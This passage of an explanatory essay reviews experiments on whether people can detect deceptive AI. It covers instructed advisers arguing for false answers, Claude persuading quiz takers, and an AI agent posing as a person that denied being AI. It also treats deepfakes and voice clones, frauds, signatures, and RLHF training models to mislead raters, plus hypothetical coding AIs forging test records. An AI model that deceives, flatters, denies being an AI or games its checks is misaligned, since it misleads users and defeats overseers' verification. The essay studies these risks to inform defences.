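| 3: GPT-4.5, 420 students | yes | 95% | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3: same experiment | no | 95% | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4: GPT-5, online sample | yes | 90% | 90% | 55% | not tested |
| 4: human advisers, online sample | yes | 90% | 51% | 45% | not tested |

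(The 420 students in the third experiment include about half who received only a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The figures for that experiment in the table are for conversations.)

Participants who never learned the correct answers trusted an adviser that had been wrong four times in a row as much as one that had been right four times. In the second experiment, 89 percent trusted the bad adviser and 90 percent trusted the good one. In the third, 48 percent trusted the bad adviser and 38 percent the good one, a difference that could be due to chance. Participants who did learn the correct answers were more cautious with the bad adviser, but 61 percent of them still followed it in the first experiment.

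That figure needs some context. The adviser had been wrong on all four earlier questions, but on the fifth it was right about half the time, so following it was not always a mistake. The fifth question was also the one about which the participant felt least sure. People who are unsure may change their answer without any advice, so the researchers estimated how many would switch by chance as

chance of switching = (1 − c)/2,

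where c is the participant's confidence, from 0 to 1. Somebody who is certain never switches, and somebody with no idea switches half the time. With confidence around 21 percent, about 40 percent would have switched anyway. The bad adviser therefore moved roughly 20 people in 100 beyond what chance would explain.

The third experiment gave the adviser a harder task, because the fifth question was the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, and the adviser always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had seen four of its mistakes revealed, it still persuaded 21 percent, compared with about 3 percent expected by chance. That group had only about fifty people, and the difference could be due to chance (p = .067).

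After participants had seen an adviser proved right four times, it persuaded 67 percent of them to abandon a correct answer in which they had 95 percent confidence. Only 38 percent gave in when the earlier correct answers had not been revealed. This comes close to the hardest case for trusting by default, a system that is honest until it matters. The feedback taught participants how reliable the adviser had been, but this misled them about what it would do next.

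Trust in these experiments started high. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 83 percent of the participants who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any record. Human advisers persuaded 50 percent. The gap partly reflects knowledge and effort, since the human advisers were other participants arguing for assigned answers they often did not understand, and their messages were about a quarter as long. When feedback confirmed that a human adviser had been right four times, participants followed that adviser only slightly more often (51 percent compared with 45), perhaps because a poor explanation undermined the good record.

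The conversations in the first experiment left people no better informed. On the fifth question, 51 percent were right before talking to the adviser and 47 percent afterwards. Their average confidence rose from 21 to 76 percent.

In the first three experiments, people who said they enjoyed effortful thinking were harder to persuade, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation on the scale measuring that enjoyment. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about physics, logic or probability answered more questions correctly at the start but were no harder to persuade. Similarly, in human lie detection, police officers with years of experience do little better than students.

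### What people already knew

Participants resisted many more of the lies in an experiment by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Of the 1,242 people recruited online, 888 took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 worked as persuaders. Some quiz takers chatted with a human persuader, others chatted with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a control group of 180 worked alone. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to push the right answer or the wrong one.

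Quiz takers earned money for correct answers and persuaders earned money for success, which removes one doubt about the experiments by Jones's group, who paid nothing for accuracy. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for in 88.6 percent of responses when that answer was right and 45.7 percent when it was wrong. For human persuaders, the figures were 85.1 and 35.4 percent. Claude was therefore about ten points better than paid humans at misleading people, but quiz takers still rejected more than half of its false recommendations.

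They could do this largely because they often knew the answer already. The control group got 70.2 percent of the questions right without any help, while the participants in the experiments on advisers got about half right. The paper's accuracy figures make it possible to calculate what the persuaders added:

| Quiz takers | Correct when persuader pushed the right answer | Correct when persuader pushed the wrong answer | Average | d' |
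|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | 70.2% | 70.2% | 70.2% | 1.06 |
| With a human persuader | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% | 1.09 |
| With Claude | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% | 1.06 |

Here d' measures how well people separate good recommendations from bad ones. With Claude as the persuader, H is the share who chose the recommended answer when it was right (0.824), and F is the share who chose it when it was wrong (1 − 0.551 = 0.449), so d' = z(0.824) − z(0.449) ≈ 1.06. People who worked alone, without recommendations, would also have scored 1.06 if they had been given a persuader and ignored it completely.

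So the conversations made quiz takers more willing to accept any recommendation, true or false, without changing how well they recognised false ones. The calculation uses group averages, and the paper also reports compliance rates for right answers that are several points higher than these accuracy rates. Using those compliance rates would put d' with Claude at about 1.3, but people who worked alone have no compliance rate for comparison.

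Accepting more recommendations is a good policy if most of them are right. With these figures, a quiz taker who talked to Claude would do better than one working alone if fewer than about 45 percent of its recommendations were false. If one in a hundred were false, the quiz taker would get about 82 percent right instead of 70. Like the Park-Levine formula, this calculation treats every mistake as equally serious.

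Liu and colleagues ran a follow-up with the Chinese model DeepSeek v3 and partly different questions, including some on finance and conspiracy theories. The results were less favourable to the quiz takers. Those working alone got 75.3 percent right, with a d' of about 1.4, while those with DeepSeek averaged about 70.7 percent, with a d' of about 1.2.

The experiments on advisers show the same pattern when participants are sorted by what they knew. Across all four, Jones and colleagues found that AI advisers persuaded 81 percent of people who disagreed with them when arguing for the right answer and 71 percent when arguing for the wrong one. This "truth advantage" was about one percentage point for participants who had been 50 percent confident in their answer and 17 points for those who had been 90 percent confident. Nearly all of it came from people who had the right answer and were sure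 of it.

However, people's confidence is not a reliable sign of when they can safely resist. In these experiments, 45 percent of the answers people gave with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong. The researchers had picked questions with tempting wrong answers, so this figure is probably higher than it would be in daily life.

The truth advantage also depended on conversation. When the adviser gave only a hint such as "The correct answer is: X", participants were as ready to accept a false hint as a true one. Discussion gave them a chance to see a bad argument fail. One puzzle asked when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The answer is day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5, it gave up in 54 percent of the conversations, because simple arithmetic rules that answer out. No such reversal occurred on eleven of the thirty questions. People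 have some protection when they can check an answer by reasoning, but most questions about medicine, law or money can't be checked so easily.

In the fourth experiment, arguing for a false answer reduced human advisers' persuasiveness more than GPT-5's, though the difference was not statistically significant. Human advisers persuaded 65 percent when arguing for the truth and 33 percent when arguing for a false answer, while GPT-5 persuaded 78 percent and 63 percent. Human advisers did worst, at 26 percent, when arguing for a false answer they had rejected themselves. People seem to find it hard to make a good case for something they think is untrue. If a language model lacks this handicap, its lies will be more convincing than human ones for a reason unrelated to its manner.

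### Growing suspicion over repeated rounds

In the quiz experiment, Claude's influence declined as the quiz went on. Its lead over the human persuaders began at about 13 percentage points and shrank by about one point with each question. Compliance with Claude's false recommendations fell by 1.6 points per question, or about 14 points from the first question to the tenth, while compliance with its true ones did not fall significantly. Compliance with the human persuaders did not change.

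One explanation is that quiz takers learned from noticing when Claude argued for a wrong answer. Those who had stayed at least 80 percent confident of the right answer while Claude argued for the wrong one later complied with Claude 60.5 percent of the time, compared with 72.6 percent otherwise. Knowledgeable quiz takers are more likely both to have this experience and to resist later, so the difference might reflect their knowledge rather than learning. But the same comparison for human persuaders showed almost no difference (59.1 and 60.0 percent), which makes knowledge a less likely explanation.

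This seems to contradict the finding that people without feedback do not learn to distrust a bad adviser. On the early questions, participants in the third of those experiments resisted false claims more than true ones. The adviser won 48 percent of disagreements when it was wrong and 81 percent when it was right. But on the fifth question, these participants trusted it as much as anyone else. Jones's group think people may feel sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser is unreliable.

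The two results are closer than they look. The comparison without feedback in the third experiment had only 97 people, so its margin of error was about 20 points and it could easily have missed a 14-point decline. The quiz was also twice as long and its questions were easier, which gave people more chances to see that Claude was wrong. People who don't know enough to notice such errors can't learn from them.

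Style may also have contributed. Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote about 14. It also hedged less and used more words such as "absolutely" and "completely". Those words were the only stylistic feature that statistically accounted for part of Claude's advantage, though the researchers treat that analysis as exploratory. Hedging gave away the guilty chatbot at the Italian festival, but it would not have exposed a persuader like Claude. However, both models were following their prompts, which told Claude to persuade and the festival chatbot to avoid suspicion.

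### Mistaken or misleading

At the end of the adviser experiments, participants rated how likely it was that the adviser's false statements were accidental errors, and how likely it was that somebody had instructed it to argue for wrong answers. In the first experiment, people who had just watched the adviser fail four times gave accidental error an average rating of 5.7 on a seven-point scale and deliberate instruction 5.9. The two ratings were also nearly equal for the adviser that was right half the time (both 4.9) and the one that was always right before the last question (4.3 and 4.2).

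The advisers argued for false answers only because they were instructed to, and the same models could answer such questions correctly when asked neutrally. They were deceptive by the definition in section 1, and participants could not tell their deception from error.

A user who mistakes deception for incompetence will check the wrong answers. Errors tend to occur on hard questions, so someone who thinks an assistant is merely fallible will double-check the difficult answers and trust the easy ones. But a system that misleads on purpose will do so where it has something to gain, whether the question is hard or easy. The participants could have settled the question by asking another copy of the model that did not have the special instructions, but the experiment did not allow this.

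Participants' opinions also did not match their behaviour. After the last conversation, they rated the always-wrong adviser at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, although 61 percent of them had just adopted its answer. People who say in surveys that they distrust AI may therefore still follow its advice.

### Explanations for wrong answers

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) tested whether the explanations chatbots usually give with their answers help people find mistakes. People saw AI answers with different kinds of explanation and judged whether each answer was correct. Explanations, including a display of the model's reasoning steps, led people to accept more answers as correct.

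The study measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. It was especially high when the explanation gave only the case for the answer, and lowest when it gave both merits and weaknesses. With 25 participants in each group, the results are suggestive at best. They fit the experiments on advisers, where arguing changed people's minds. In the third of those experiments, a conversation persuaded 42 percent of participants and a bare hint persuaded 17 percent, although both recommended the same wrong answers.

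Deceptive explanations by language models may be more persuasive than honest ones. A 2025 conference paper, cited in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), found that they changed beliefs about misinformation more often.

People also rated an AI more highly when it argued for a conspiracy theory than when it argued against one. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants named a conspiracy theory that they found partly credible, and an AI argued either for or against it. Participants who heard the case for the theory said that the AI gave them more new information (6.2 on a ten-point scale, compared with 5.1), made stronger arguments, and was more collaborative. Their trust in AI in general also rose more, by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale compared with 0.37.

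Participants trusted the misleading AI slightly more, although the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance. This counts against the hope that people will feel uneasy while an AI misleads them. The researchers think the AI arguing against a theory seemed adversarial because it challenged something the participant was inclined to believe, while the other AI agreed with them. If so, an AI can deceive people more easily when they already want to hold the false belief. Similarly, in the experiments on advisers, an opening message that flattered the participant predicted success more strongly than any other tactic.

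### A week with a false friend

All the participants described so far had some warning. The festival visitors knew that one chatbot was guilty, the quiz takers knew that their partner's input "may or may not be helpful", and the students knew that their adviser might be wrong. Levine's theory predicts that people without such a warning will hardly think about deception, and one experiment gave its participants no warning.

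*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) examines romance scams, in which criminals build an emotional relationship with a victim over weeks of text messages and then steer the victim towards a fake investment. The researchers interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations, many of them victims of trafficking. From late 2024 on, they asked 34 of the interviewees about AI, and all 34 said they used ChatGPT daily, mostly to translate, polish or draft messages.

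The researchers then ran a trial of the trust-building stage. Over seven days, 22 participants exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners, both of whom they believed were people, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. One was a university employee who had received six hours of training based on scammers' playbooks. The other was an AI agent, built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a backstory, a memory of earlier chats and software that added typos and delays.

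Participants scored the AI significantly higher than the human on trust questionnaires (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About ten participants (46 percent) installed the AI's app, and about four (18 percent) installed the human's. The two partners recommended different apps with different stories, so the apps themselves may explain some of the gap. The human partners were also far less practised than real scammers.

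A few participants suspected something, usually because their partner knew so much, but nearly all of them eventually decided that the partner was human. One participant asked their partner outright whether he was using AI to write his answers, and believed him when he said that he was typing between work projects. When the AI forgot a participant's name, it apologised for being forgetful, and the participant accepted this. In other tests, the researchers gave three commercial models the same instructions to pose as a person and put five versions of the question "Are you an AI?" to each of them twenty times. The models denied being AI every time.

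After the week ended, the researchers revealed that one of the two partners had been an AI, and 20 of the 22 participants (91 percent) correctly said which. The researchers attribute this to hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as more obvious than they were, but that bias alone would not make the answers correct. Like the festival visitors, the participants now knew that exactly one of two candidates was the impostor. There had evidently been signs during the week, but nobody had asked the question that would have made the participants look for them.

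This fits Levine's truth-default account better than the idea that people can't see the signs. But the experiment shows only that people can recognise an AI by its manner once they think to ask, which is narrower than detecting lies about facts. Knowing that an adviser is an AI does not reveal whether its advice is honest. In the fourth adviser experiment, 94 percent of the participants who talked to GPT-5 also recognised it as an AI, but it still persuaded most of them.

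The sample was small, most participants came from a university network, and ten of the 32 who started the main study withdrew, for reasons the researchers say were unrelated to the study. Participants also had to keep chatting every day, while a real target could stop replying. Installing an app is a much smaller commitment than investing one's savings.

### Checks that the experiments ruled out

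The older lie detection experiments denied judges access to records, witnesses and extra time, and most of the experiments with AI also limit checking. Quiz takers could be excluded for searching the web or using AI tools. The festival players had nothing to look up. The students who talked to advisers were told not to use Google or textbooks, and across the four experiments the researchers removed 25 participants who admitted to consulting outside sources. They had good reason to do this, because a participant who looks up the answer doesn't show how persuasive the adviser is. But checking outside sources is what optimists say people do when they have doubts.

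The results therefore support the pessimist's view, already tested in older experiments, that people who don't know the subject and have only an AI's words to go on accept its false claims about as readily as its true ones. The results do not support the claim that people have no other defence, because the experiments removed it.

These experiments came closest to restoring outside evidence by revealing the correct answers after each conversation. In the third adviser experiment, this cut the always-wrong adviser's success on the last question from 48 to 21 percent. The effect was large for a single kind of evidence, but the evidence was also unusually good. It arrived within seconds, left no doubt about who was right, and came from a source participants had no reason to question. Jones's group point out that real feedback is often late or ambiguous. Someone who follows bad advice about a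 diet or a career may wait years to find out, and may then blame something else.

Feedback outside the experiment can also be unreliable. The participants trusted the screen that displayed the correct answers, and the researchers list this as a limitation. A person who searches the web to check a chatbot's claim may find pages, images or documents that an AI produced.

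## Does outside evidence survive a liar that can forge it?

The students who caught their friends lying relied on evidence that was almost always genuine. An AI system that can write a false answer can also create a web page and a photograph to support it, and imitate the voice of a colleague confirming it. If outside evidence is people's main defence against lies, such forgeries could make it unreliable.

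### What forgery does to a record check

The hypothetical record check from section 3 flagged 80 percent of lies and 5 percent of true statements, a likelihood ratio of 16. Suppose liars learn to forge the records, so the check flags only 10 percent of lies but still flags 5 percent of true statements. The ratio falls to 0.10/0.05, or 2. If lies and true statements are equally common, a flagged statement is now 67 percent likely to be a lie, down from 94 percent.

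The table shows what happens when 100 of 1,000 statements are lies.

| | Lies flagged | Truths flagged | Flags that are right | Lies among statements that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before forgery | 80 | 45 | 64% | 2.3% |
| After forgery | 10 | 45 | 18% | 9.5% |

The last column probably matters most. Before the forgeries, a clean record lowered the chance of a lie from 10 percent to 2.3 percent, so relaxing was reasonable. After them, it lowered the chance only to 9.5 percent, but someone who didn't know about the forgeries would relax just as much.

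The ratio can also fall below 1. If forged records are tidier than real ones, the check might flag 2 percent of lies and 5 percent of truths, and a flag would be weak evidence that the speaker is honest. This reversal has happened with pictures of faces.

### How well people spot fakes

*As good as chance* (Alexander Diel and colleagues, 2024) reviews how well people recognise deepfakes, AI-made content meant to pass as real. It pools 56 papers with 86,155 participants, from a search that ran until October 2024.

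| Medium | Average accuracy | Interval | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | 62.1% | 38–83% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 48–67% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42–65% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37–66% | 15 |
| All | 55.5% | 49–62% | 67 |

Every interval includes 50 percent. The overall average is within two percentage points of Bond and DePaulo's figure for lies, though the task is different. A deepfake can be harmless, such as a synthetic voice reading an audiobook, and a genuine photograph can mislead if its caption is false.

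The review also estimates from an odds ratio that people have only a 39 percent chance of detecting a deepfake. That fits an overall accuracy of 55.5 percent if people recognise about 72 percent of real items, so truth bias seems to extend to pictures and recordings. Stockner, Convertino and colleagues (2026), in *Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?*, pooled 36 studies of still faces and found that people were 56.1 percent accurate and did better on real faces than on fake ones.

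*As good as chance* reports that accuracy rose to 65.1 percent in experiments that tried to improve it, and Stockner and colleagues report 62.2 percent for the experiments they pooled. The first figure includes experiments where an AI helped or researchers exaggerated the flaws in the fakes, so it partly reflects better tools. Training people to detect fakes without such help has had less consistent results. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* (2026), brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to synthetic speech but didn't improve their judgments. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025) found in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces* that people with exceptional memories for faces spotted synthetic faces better than ordinary participants did. Nobody has convincingly shown that similarly gifted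 judges exist for lie detection.

### Newer faces and voices

Many of the pooled studies used older generators. In *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025) gave ChatGPT real photographs of strangers and asked it to invent a new person with the same background, lighting and general appearance. They then adjusted the brightness, contrast and blur of the results so that image quality would not give them away. The 110 participants judged about 20 percent of the invented faces and about 38 percent of the real ones to be computer-generated. A verdict of "computer-generated" therefore had a likelihood ratio of about 0.5, which made it evidence that the face was real.

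A second group of 115 people judged photographs of celebrities and was right 52 percent of the time, although the researchers had expected celebrities to be harder to fake because viewers know what they look like. People accepted real photographs more often when they knew the face, 79 percent of the time for faces they knew very well and 59 percent for faces they hardly knew. Familiarity didn't help them spot fakes, and they identified 34 percent of those showing barely known faces and 29 percent of those showing very well-known ones.

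In a third experiment, each picture appeared between two photographs of the same celebrity, both labelled as real. Accuracy rose to 58 percent, and people caught 56 percent of the fakes, up from 32. They also rejected more genuine photographs (38 percent, up from 30), so the likelihood ratio of a "fake" verdict rose only from about 1.1 to 1.5. Reliable reference material helps, but people comparing pictures by eye gain little from it.

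Voices matter more for fraud, because a caller can use a fake one in real time. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) compared generic AI voices with clones, each built from about four minutes of a real person's speech. Listeners distinguished the generic voices from human ones fairly well (a d' of 1.30), but could barely distinguish the clones (a d' of 0.10). They judged 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real voices to be human.

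Voice clones also preserve the speaker's identity. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, cloned 220 speakers and played pairs of clips to 304 listeners, who had to say whether both came from the same person. Nobody told the listeners that some of the voices were artificial. The typical listener answered "same person" 83 percent of the time when one clip was a clone of the other speaker, and 11 percent of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. So people are good at recognising voices, and clones work because listeners rely on that ability.

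A separate group of 300 listeners knew that some clips were artificial and identified 60.8 percent of the clones. They did better with longer clips, but most of the clips were only a few seconds long.

Someone who is good at detecting AI-generated faces may be poor at detecting AI-generated voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 young adults on both. Participants correctly judged 65.5 percent of faces (d' 0.85) and 54.0 percent of cloned voices (d' 0.20), and skill at one hardly predicted skill at the other. Their confidence did not predict whether they had judged a voice correctly. The faces came from Adobe's Firefly, and the gap between this result and the one with ChatGPT's faces suggests that accuracy depends heavily on the generator.

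The largest of these studies points the same way. Müller and Choong (2026), in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, collected 35,532 judgments from 1,768 people who played an online listening game covering 138 speech systems. Players recognised 71.2 percent of the fakes overall but only 61.3 percent of those from commercial services, which a fraudster can rent. Practice helped slightly. Accuracy was 67 percent in the first five rounds and 71 percent after fifteen, with the right answer shown each time. (Müller also works for Resemble AI, which sells synthetic voices.)

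*Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) did use scam scripts. AI and human voices read the openings of fraudulent calls, with the same "uh" and "um" written into both versions. Listeners were right 37.5 percent of the time, and they often cited pauses and filler words as signs of a human speaker. The study had only 22 listeners, two human voices and two artificial ones, so the score may reflect those particular voices more than how well people detect AI in scam calls.

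In nearly all of these experiments, people knew that fakes were present, so detection may be worse in ordinary life, as Ivory and colleagues point out.

### How two frauds came to light

In January 2024, a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering firm, received a message, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, about a "confidential transaction". Fortune (2024) reports that the employee was suspicious but set his doubts aside after a video call with the officer and several other colleagues. Everyone else on the call was a deepfake made from publicly available recordings, according to the police account in Business Insider. Dezeen reports that the employee made 15 transfers totaling HK$200 million (about US$25.6 million) to five local bank accounts.

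He discovered the fraud when he checked with the head office in Britain. The company began its own inquiry about a week after the first message. The South China Morning Post reported that Arup had confirmed it was the victim, and that Hong Kong police said this was the first such scheme they had seen that used a fake video conference.

The employee was right to be suspicious at first, and his suspicion had the kind of trigger Levine describes. He then looked for more evidence, as a careful person should, but got it from a channel the fraudsters controlled. The faces on the call must have seemed like separate witnesses, but one group had made them all, so their agreement was no stronger evidence than one person's word.

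The better check, a phone call, would have cost little compared with the loss it could prevent. Suppose that delaying an honest transfer for a call costs $100 in time. By the trust threshold from section 4, believing the request without a call is sensible only if the chance of fraud is below 100/25,600,100, or about one in 256,000.

In the other case, that same month, an estimated tens of thousands of Democrats received a recorded call in a clone of President Biden's voice, telling them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. Barrington and colleagues report that Steven Kramer, a political consultant, was behind the calls, and that a magician named Paul Carpenter made the audio for $150 with a cloning service that cost as little as $5 a month. Kramer was fined $6 million and criminally charged, and Lingo Telecom, which transmitted the calls, was fined $1 million.

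Here the message itself was suspicious, since a president has no obvious motive to keep his own party's voters at home. Investigators traced the calls to Lingo through telephone companies' records, and Carpenter told a reporter that he had made the recording. Outside evidence exposed both cases, but too late to stop the transfers or the calls. As with the lies that students recalled, we can't tell from discovered cases how many others went undetected.

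### Evidence that is expensive to forge

The frauds succeeded with evidence that was cheap to make and failed against evidence the fraudsters could not reach. The record check shows why this difference matters. Suppose that a share f of lies come with a forged record that always passes, and that the check still catches 80 percent of the rest. Then

likelihood ratio = 0.80 × (1 − f)/0.05 = 16 × (1 − f).

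The ratio falls from 16 to 2 when f is 7/8, meaning that seven in eight lies come with a forgery. If forging the record is hard enough that only one in eight does, the ratio is still 14. So a type of evidence can remain useful even if somebody could in principle forge it, as long as few liars do.

| Evidence | What a liar must do to forge it |
|---|---|
| Photograph, message or web page | Use a generator, and perhaps register a web address |
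| Voice or video call that the other side starts | Collect public recordings and clone them |
| Call back on a number already known to be right | Intercept the line, or recruit the person who answers |
| Bank's own ledger, read through the bank | Break into the bank's systems |
| Physical inspection | Alter the object or bribe the inspector |
| Digitally signed file | Steal the signing key, or trick its owner into signing |

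In the first two rows, the liar supplies the evidence and controls how it reaches the person checking. The evidence in the other rows comes from somebody else, through a route the person checking chose. A familiar voice is weak evidence on an incoming call, but much stronger evidence if the listener hung up and dialled the number in the company directory.

A deceptive AI may have access to records that a human con artist can't reach. A coding system that can write files on the user's machine can easily write the record of tests it claims to have run. That record is good evidence only if a separate program keeps it where the system can't alter it. Similarly, if an assistant manages its user's email and summarises messages from the bank, the user has to open the bank's own site for independent information. A system skilled at breaking into computers could forge even that evidence more easily.

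Several pieces of evidence are better than one only if they have different origins. An AI that can write one supporting web page can write ten, so ten pages from it are no stronger evidence than one.

### What a signature proves

Digital signatures aim to make files expensive to forge, however easily a generator can imitate their contents. They work in four steps:

1. A camera or program computes a hash of the file, a short number that changes if anyone alters the content.
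2. It combines the hash with a private key, a secret number that only the signer holds, to produce the signature.
3. The file carries the signature, along with a certificate in which a trusted authority vouches for the signer's identity.
4. The recipient's software recomputes the hash and uses the signer's public key to confirm that the signature matches.

Nobody without the private key can feasibly produce a signature that passes the last step. The main standard for signing pictures, video and sound comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group that includes Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC. The standard's records, called Content Credentials, can list the device that made a file, the edits since then and any use of an AI generator.

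A valid signature proves that the holder of a particular key signed this content and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the content is true. A camera will sign a photograph of a staged scene or of another picture on a screen, and a company can sign a false statement. Similarly, a signed answer from a chatbot would prove which company's system wrote it, but not whether the system was misleading anyone. Signers can also make mistakes. In September 2025 Nikon revoked its cameras' certificates after a photographer obtained a valid signature for a picture that the signing camera had not taken.

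Signatures protect people against impersonation, and would have helped in Hong Kong if Arup had required a signed instruction for every large payment. They help less with an unsigned picture from an unknown source, because the strength of a missing signature as evidence of fakery depends on what share of genuine photographs are signed. Suppose that no fake carries a valid camera signature. If 5 percent of genuine photographs are signed, a fake is only about 1.05 times as likely as a genuine photograph to lack a signature. If 95 percent are signed, it is 20 times as likely.

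Present use is much closer to the first case. Some cameras and phones can attach Content Credentials, and some AI companies attach them to generated images, but a screenshot removes them and many platforms do not display them. When Washington Post reporters posted an AI-made video with credentials on eight social platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told viewers that it was not real. A California law passed that year requires large platforms to disclose such data from 2027, and camera and phone makers to offer it on new devices from 2028. In 2026 most viewers can still infer almost nothing from a missing credential, because missing credentials are normal.

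A generator can also hide a watermark in the sound or image itself, which can survive some copying that would strip out a signature. Bhatti and colleagues note that these methods typically depend on adoption across a whole system, and a fraudster can choose a generator that leaves no mark.

### Real evidence dismissed as fake

Forgery also lets a liar caught on a genuine recording say that an AI made it. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron named this advantage the "liar's dividend". An essay from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute, explains their reasoning that such claims become more persuasive as people learn how realistic deepfakes have become.

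Kaylyn Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno tested the idea in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, who learned about real scandals involving politicians. In some versions the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. According to Williamson's *How politicians’ claims of “fake news” undermine political accountability*, this preserved more support than apologising or staying silent, and it worked on voters of different parties. It worked less well when the scandal involved video evidence.

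People still gave video special weight in those experiments, but it is doubtful that they will continue to, because trust in genuine recordings appears to be falling. In the listening game, players recognised 72.7 percent of real clips in 2021 and 64.1 percent in 2026. Their accuracy on fakes hardly changed, going from 72.9 to 71.2 percent. Müller and Choong conclude that people have begun to distrust real speech and have not become worse at hearing the flaws in fakes.

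Signal detection theory suggests that the fakes improved and listeners also became more suspicious. If listeners had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes. Instead, their sensitivity (d') fell from about 1.2 to 0.9, while their bias moved from neutral to slightly in favour of "fake". These changes roughly cancelled out for fake clips, but both made people worse at accepting real ones. The likelihood ratio for a "fake" verdict fell from 2.7 to 2.0, mostly because listeners wrongly rejected more genuine speech. The comparison is imperfect, since players chose to take part and many of the real clips in 2026 came from collections that did not exist in 2021.

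In a smaller experiment, real recordings became less believable when the fakes around them were better. Lavan and colleagues mixed the same 40 human voices with generic AI voices for one group of listeners and with voice clones for another. The first group called 81 percent of the human voices human, and the second only 62 percent.

Warnings have a similar drawback. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (2026), about 1,000 people watched a deepfaked video of a witness. Those who were warned rated the video as much more likely to be fake and as less reliable. They were right, but a general warning doesn't identify which videos are fake, so a juror who hears one before genuine testimony may discount that too. A British accent also made the witness seem faker than an Indian accent did, so people were partly responding to something that had no bearing on authenticity.

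Specific evidence works better than general suspicion. In one of the experiments on scandals, a fact-check removed the advantage the politician had gained from the false denial. A chatbot whose answer conflicts with a document could likewise suggest that the document is a forgery. The user would then have to check with whoever issued it, through a channel the chatbot does not control.

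## Can people check an AI that knows more than they do?

To check a claim, people need knowledge and time as well as access to the evidence. Suppose a patient uploads genuine blood test results and a chatbot tells him they are nothing to worry about. He can reread the numbers, but he doesn't know what they mean, and his doctor can't see him for three weeks.

### What a person can check

Anyone can check some of an AI's claims, and a lie about these succeeds only if nobody checks. For example, if a chatbot says that a shop opens at nine or that a contract has a cancellation fee on page 4, the user can ring the shop or read the page.

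For other claims, people can test the result even if they can't follow how the AI reached it. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 89 × 97 works. This check is valid regardless of how the AI found the numbers or why it offered them.

Tests of a computer program are less conclusive, because they cover only the inputs people try. If a program fails on one input in ten, three randomly chosen tests will expose the fault 27 percent of the time, and 34 tests will expose it 97 percent of the time. These figures assume that the tests are a fair sample of the inputs the program will face. If the AI can guess which inputs people will try, it can write a program that works on those and fails on others.

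The hardest claims to check are those that people can find to be false only after the harm is done, such as that a medicine is safe to take for twenty years or that a pension plan will pay out. Sometimes people can turn such a claim into one they can test in advance. For example, a company can check whether its backups will work after a fire by restoring them to a spare machine, but no similar test exists for a pension.

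### Finding the error without finding the lie

Someone deciding whether to act on an AI's answer mainly needs to know whether it is wrong, whereas lie detection experiments test whether people can tell that a speaker is lying. If an AI gives the wrong answer for 87 × 97, a user who gets 8,439 on a calculator is protected, whether the AI made a mistake or was trying to mislead him. He doesn't have to interpret its manner or decide whether a machine can have beliefs. In the adviser experiments by Jones and colleagues, participants couldn't tell whether they were being misled deliberately or by accident, but seeing the correct answers still made them much harder to mislead.

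Checking for errors also covers more cases than detecting lies does. A perfect lie detector would give no warning about a chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose because its training data contained a misprint.

Intent matters when people judge the answers they haven't checked by the ones they have. As section 4 explained, this works only if the unchecked answers resemble the checked ones. If a system were right on everything people check and wrong on everything else, people would find no errors.

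Unpredictable checks are a partial remedy. If a user checks each answer with probability c, and the system can't tell which ones he will check, the chance of catching at least one of k lies is

1 − (1 − c)^k.

Checking one answer in 20 would catch at least one of 20 lies 64 percent of the time, and at least one of 60 lies 95 percent of the time. But a single lie about something important would go undetected 95 percent of the time. These figures also depend on each check showing whether the answer is true, which is impossible for a claim whose truth becomes clear only after the harm is done.

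Intent also affects what to do after finding a wrong answer. If it was a mistake, the user can correct it and be more careful with similar questions. If it was a lie, he also has reason to doubt the system on other subjects and to expect another false explanation when he challenges it.

### Training on approval

Developers depend on people's ability to check answers when they train chatbots on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A second model, the reward model, usually learns to predict the ratings and is then used in place of the raters. If the raters can't tell a right answer from one that merely looks right, the training rewards both.

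Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes models better at convincing people of wrong answers. They used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and one that wrote programs. People judged each model's work from before and after RLHF, without knowing which was which. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, judged the answers and had three minutes per question. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs. They had ten minutes per program and could run tests on it. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts.

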